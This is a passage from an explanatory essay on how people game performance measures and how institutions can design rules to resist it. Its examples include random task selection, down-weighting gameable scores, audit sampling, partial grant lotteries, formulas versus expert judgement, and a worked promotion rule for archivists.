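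A random draw can make a measure harder to game even when everyone knows the rule. In the earlier example of a 40-hour week, the best split for the archive was 8 hours on the catalogue and 32 on everything else, but an archivist who cared only about the count spent all 40 on the catalogue. Suppose the committee instead announces that it will judge candidates on only one of the two tasks, drawn at random after the year ends, with a one in three chance of the catalogue and a two in three chance of the other work. If the score on each task rises with the square root of the hours spent on it, an archivist who wants the highest expected score will choose the 8 and 32 hour split. The committee gets the best split and has to measure only one task. But a candidate who is excellent with readers may lose because the committee drew the catalogue.

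Choosing the criteria after the work is done has a similar effect, and it lets a committee discount any measure that candidates have obviously gamed. To limit favouritism, Manheim suggests publishing the full list of measures in advance and allowing the committee only to drop some or change their weights. An uninvolved third party could also make that decision.

A pass mark removes the reward for pushing a number above the mark, though people may treat the threshold as a target. In Manheim's example from aviation, a rule capped the hours that crews could be on duty. Airlines then tried to keep crews as close to the cap as possible, so some crews may now be more overworked than before the rule.

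Manheim also recommends that designers try to game a measure themselves before adopting it and set a date to review it. Sometimes the best choice is to keep the measure but attach no reward to it. For example, an archive could use update counts to find people who are falling behind and pair them with colleagues who are doing well.

### Giving a gameable score less weight

When candidates inflate a score, a sensible committee checks how well the score still predicts merit and reduces its weight to match. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) proves that the committee can do better by committing to an even lower weight.

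Suppose a museum scores its curators and wants each one's pay grade to match their merit, which has a variance of 1. The score equals merit exactly while nothing depends on it, so the museum raises the grade by one point for each point of score. Curators then game the score. Each one adds points equal to their gaming ability times the weight on the score, which is the number of grade points awarded per point of score. Gaming ability also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to merit.

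Half of the variation in scores now comes from gaming, so a point of score predicts only half a point of merit. The museum cuts the weight to 0.5. Curators then game less, the scores become more reliable, and the museum's next estimate is that a point of score predicts 0.8 points of merit. If the museum keeps adjusting, the weight settles at about 0.68, where it equals the merit that a point of score predicts.

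The table shows the average squared gap between grade and merit at different weights, after an adjustment for the average amount of gaming.

| Weight on the score | Error from gaming in the scores | Error from a weight that doesn't fit the scores | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At full weight, the museum does no better than if it ignored the score. At 0.68, the weight fits the scores as well as possible. Lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit, but reduces gaming enough to make the scores noticeably more informative. The total error is smallest at a weight of about 0.59, where it is 9% lower than at 0.68.

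The museum will find this promise hard to keep. Once curators have responded to a weight of 0.59, their scores will justify a weight of 0.74, and the museum will be tempted to switch to it. If curators expect the switch, they will game more from the start. It would help to set the weight in a rule that the museum can't change until the next round.

Frankel and Kartik point out that a college that gives exam scores less weight than is justified puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals, so a regulator or an agreement between colleges may have to impose the lower weight. The result also doesn't apply directly when one score decides who gets a single post, because multiplying every score by 0.59 leaves the same person in first place. A lower weight on that score changes the outcome only if other evidence, or chance, gets more weight.

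Frankel and Kartik assume that all effort to raise the score is gaming. If some of it is useful, as when students study for an exam, putting less weight on the score also discourages useful effort.

### When a scoring rule can induce real work

Kleinberg and Raghavan examine when an evaluator can get people to raise their scores by doing the work the scores are meant to measure. In their main example, a teacher bases course grades on a test and homework. Students can raise their grades by studying, cheating on the test or copying homework answers from the internet.

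Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. Cheating or copying is the faster way to raise one mark. But raising both by 2 points takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, so studying is faster by 20 minutes.

The teacher still has to balance the weights of the test and the homework. If the test decides the whole grade, an hour of cheating earns 3 points and an hour of studying earns 2. If the test and the homework each count for half, studying still earns 2 points an hour, while cheating on the test and copying homework each earn 1.5. With these numbers, studying earns the most points per hour whenever the test has between a third and two-thirds of the weight.

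If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, a student could spend 24 minutes on each, get the same marks as from an hour of studying, and have 12 minutes to spare. No weighting of the marks would then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a more complicated rule wouldn't help, as long as higher marks never lead to a worse grade, because if any such rule can induce the effort the teacher wants, a simple weighted sum can too. When gaming takes so little time, the teacher has to change the tasks, for example by supervising the test.

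The proof assumes that the teacher knows how much each activity adds to each mark and that students respond optimally. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies a related problem in which people may not fully understand how they are evaluated.

### The arithmetic of audits

Audits make cheating less attractive by adding a risk. For someone who considers only the money, cheating stops being worthwhile when

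chance of detection × penalty > gain

If cheating brings a promotion worth £10,000, a 2% chance of detection deters it only if the penalty is above £500,000. With a 20% chance, a penalty above £50,000 is enough. The penalty counts everything the person would lose if caught, including the gain from the promotion.

Few employers could impose a penalty of half a million pounds, so they usually have to raise the chance of detection. If the harshest penalty is dismissal, and dismissal costs the person £100,000, the chance of detection has to exceed 10% to deter cheating. EY warned its staff against cheating on tests but added no new controls to detect it, and the cheating continued.

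Auditors can detect worthless work quickly by checking a random sample. Suppose a tenth of an archivist's 4,000 updates are worthless. An auditor who checks 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one worthless update. At five minutes each, the 30 checks take two and a half hours, while checking all 4,000 would take 333 hours.

But if 2% of an honest archivist's updates look trivial, a sample of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one, so it would be unjust to punish people for a single trivial update. A fairer method is to multiply the total count by the share of the sample that passes. If 18 of the 30 updates are useful, an archivist with 4,000 updates gets credit for 2,400. Worthless updates then earn nothing on average, and nobody has to prove that the archivist meant to cheat.

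Audits don't help with work that people have stopped doing, because the update log doesn't show what was left undone, such as a letter that nobody answered. Audits may also discourage useful work. In *Organizing Data Analytics*, Alonso and Câmara (2023) model an organisation in which people produce evidence and can misreport it, and find that encouraging informative work often conflicts with discouraging misreporting. An archivist who expects trouble over any uncertain claim might avoid the collections whose ownership most needs research.

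### Caps and narrative CVs

When people compete for a few places, even honest work can be wasteful. A cap on the number of items each candidate may list reduces the reward for doing more. *Defusing the Neurosurgery Arms Race* proposes, but does not evaluate, combining such a cap with a short statement of what the applicant's research is about, tests of surgical skill on simulators, and long-term studies of whether early publications predict anything.

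A cap on the number of papers a candidate can submit weakens the incentive to produce more but doesn't remove it, because someone with more papers has more to choose from. If the quality of papers follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 averages 1.87. Going from 10 papers to 20 would double a simple count, but it improves the best paper by only a third of a standard deviation. Candidates may then compete on quality, as reformers want, or on whatever looks like quality, such as a famous journal or co-author.

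In a narrative CV, researchers explain their contributions in prose, so they get credit for work that a publication list misses, such as building a database. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) asks institutions not to judge individual researchers by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) commit to relying mainly on expert judgement and using numbers to support it.

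These commitments are easier to sign than to enforce, because a committee member can still look up a candidate's h-index in private. Narrative CVs also take longer to read than a list, may favour fluent writers, and make claims that are harder to check than a citation. To test them, a university could give one panel the candidates' narrative CVs and another panel their ordinary CVs, and later compare the work of the people each panel preferred.

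### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak applications and a random draw decides among the rest. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has used one since 2022 for its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), about 60% of applicants passed the quality threshold in each round. In the 2025–26 round, the Academy funded 244 of more than 1,200 applications, or 19%. If 60% passed again, applications in the draw had about a one in three chance of being funded.

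In a grant lottery, an applicant who is clearly above the threshold gains nothing from another publication or another month polishing the proposal, but would benefit from extra entries. With a one in three chance each time, two independent entries give a 56% chance of at least one grant. Lotteries therefore need limits on who can enter and how often. The British Academy's *Small Research Grants FAQs 2025 2026* (2025) exclude anyone who still holds one of these grants.

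The lottery raised the number of applicants from about 600 a round to over 1,100. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) used two of the Academy's fellowship schemes for comparison and also found an increase of about 500 applicants a year. Emond works for the Academy. Reviewers save time by not having to rank the good applications, but the extra applications take up some of that time.

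The share of applicants of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Both rose by six percentage points, so the change seems to come mainly from who applied rather than from how the Academy chose among them. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see the results of the research.

A German foundation that supports innovation in higher education held a lottery before peer review. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* reports that applicants sent an outline of at most 1,500 characters, and the foundation drew 500 of them to write full proposals for review, which spared the others that work. Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased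 female representation*, also estimate that the new procedure cost less. But a lottery treats men and women alike, so the change in success rates must come from who applied, what they wrote or how reviewers judged it. Comparing one programme before and after the new procedure can't easily separate these explanations.

Lotteries with a threshold can also be unfair to individuals. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a draw with equal odds may reject a proposal that is clearly better than one it funds. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) examined reviews from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. It found that under existing lottery designs, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.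 Applicants near the threshold therefore still have a strong reason to game the process.

Goldberg and colleagues propose a lottery in which the chance of selection rises steadily with the score. In one of their examples, four candidates for two places have chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. They designed it to make selection more stable, but if the chance rises gradually, the lottery should also reduce gaming, because each extra point improves a candidate's chance by less. Frankel and Kartik give the same reason for putting less weight on a gameable score.

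Promotion committees that count grants as evidence of merit should find out which grants were awarded by lottery. If two researchers passed the threshold for the draw and only one won, the grant is not evidence that the winner is the better researcher.

### Formulas and expert judgement

Replacing counts with expert judgement can make decisions less accurate, because experts are often worse than a formula at combining evidence. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues combined 17 studies of selection for jobs and university courses. Each study compared experts' overall judgements with a formula, and in all but a few the experts had at least as much information as the formula. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with later results.

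| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

An employer that hires the top tenth of applicants as ranked by a scoring formula can expect their later performance to average 0.77 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants, according to the selection formula. If the employer ranks applicants by expert judgement instead, the expected advantage is 0.49 standard deviations.

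Experts do worse than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. They may give one candidate's interview a lot of weight and then almost ignore the next candidate's. A formula that uses an expert's own average weights tends to predict better than the expert does. Experts may have real insights about particular people, but these add little on average.

The advantage of formulas varies. It disappeared for two of the outcomes when Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for formulas that fit past data too closely. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a broader review of predictions about health and behaviour by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

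These comparisons also assume that candidates don't tailor their evidence to the formula. Candidates who learn the formula can do this, which may reduce its advantage over a panel whose decisions are harder to predict. But many of the formulas in the studies used human judgements, such as interview ratings, as inputs. Midwives and doctors do the same with the Apgar score. They give a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, such as muscle tone, and add up the points. A committee can likewise have experts judge the work and use a formula to add up their marks.

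A formula also makes favouritism harder to hide. Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* lists three possible sources of partiality in peer review: prejudice against women, a preference for the reviewer's own research interests, and nepotism towards colleagues. These are concerns, not measurements, but figures from the Volkswagen Foundation are consistent with the first. In one of its programmes, women submitted one in six of the approved proposals before 2017. After the foundation introduced a partial lottery, they submitted one in four, which matched their share of the applicants. But more women also took part in the last rounds, so reviewers' bias may explain only some of the increase.

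If a university drops the h-index and lets senior professors discuss candidates until they agree, it goes back to the system that led to the complaints about favouritism in Italy. Instead, the same professors could each score the work on agreed criteria before any discussion, without assessing friends or co-authors. The committee could then combine the scores using weights fixed in advance, and give written reasons whenever it overruled the result. After some years, the university could check whether people promoted by overruling the scores had done better than the candidates ranked above them. If they hadn't, it could stop allowing exceptions.

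### A new promotion rule for an archivist

Suppose an archive has always promoted the candidate with the most catalogue updates and now wants a better rule. Six archivists are competing for one post. The archive wants readers to find what they need and staff to look after readers as well as records.

| Part of the new rule | Reason for it | Gaming that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Require 500 useful updates in three years, estimated from a random sample, and ignore any above that | Ends the reward for thousands of trivial edits | Choosing the easiest records |
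| Assess two collections that the candidate chooses and two drawn at random | Limits the value of volume and protects ordinary work | Claiming credit for a colleague's work |
| Have an outside archivist use the candidate's finding aids to answer 20 real questions from readers | Tests whether the descriptions are useful | Filling descriptions with search terms |
| Score 20 randomly chosen replies to readers | Rewards work that the old rule ignored | Answering easy letters and passing on hard ones |
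| Have two outside assessors score the work separately, without names, and combine their scores with fixed weights | Limits favouritism and inconsistency | Hinting at one's identity in the files |
| Draw lots if the top scores are too close to separate | Ends the reward for tiny advantages | Working just hard enough to reach the draw |

The sample for the first requirement gives only a rough estimate. If a candidate has made 900 updates and 60% of a sample of 30 are useful, the estimate is 540, but it could easily be off by 80. The archive should therefore check more records for anyone whose estimate is close to 500.

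The archive can use Kleinberg and Raghavan's test to choose the weights. Suppose an hour of careful description adds 3 points to the search test and 2 to the assessors' marks. An hour of adding search terms adds 5 points to the search test alone, and an hour of polishing the presentation adds 4 to the assessors' marks alone. To match the points from an hour of careful description, a candidate would need 36 minutes of adding search terms and 30 minutes of polishing, or 66 minutes in total. Careful description can therefore be the best strategy, but only if the search test gets between 40% and 50% of the two measures' combined weight.

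That is a narrow range, and the archive can only guess at these numbers. It could improve its guesses by asking a few staff who aren't candidates to spend a day trying to game the rule. If drafting software doubled what an hour of polishing achieves, a candidate could replace an hour of careful description with 51 minutes of polishing, and no weights would work. The archive would then have to change the evidence, for example by asking candidates to explain their decisions in an interview.

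The new rule also takes much more time than counting updates. The update sample takes two and a half hours per candidate. If each assessor spends 45 minutes on each of the four collections, that adds six hours, and the search test and the letters might take two hours each. The total is 12.5 hours per candidate, or 75 hours for all six. This is reasonable for a post that someone may hold for ten years but would be excessive for an annual bonus.

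The rule still gives archivists no credit for some valuable work, such as training a new colleague or noticing a leaking pipe. The archive could ask candidates to describe such work, but they could exaggerate it and the assessors would have trouble checking. It could also reduce the pay gap between the two grades. That would weaken the incentive to game any part of the rule, but also the incentive to do the useful work that the rule rewards.
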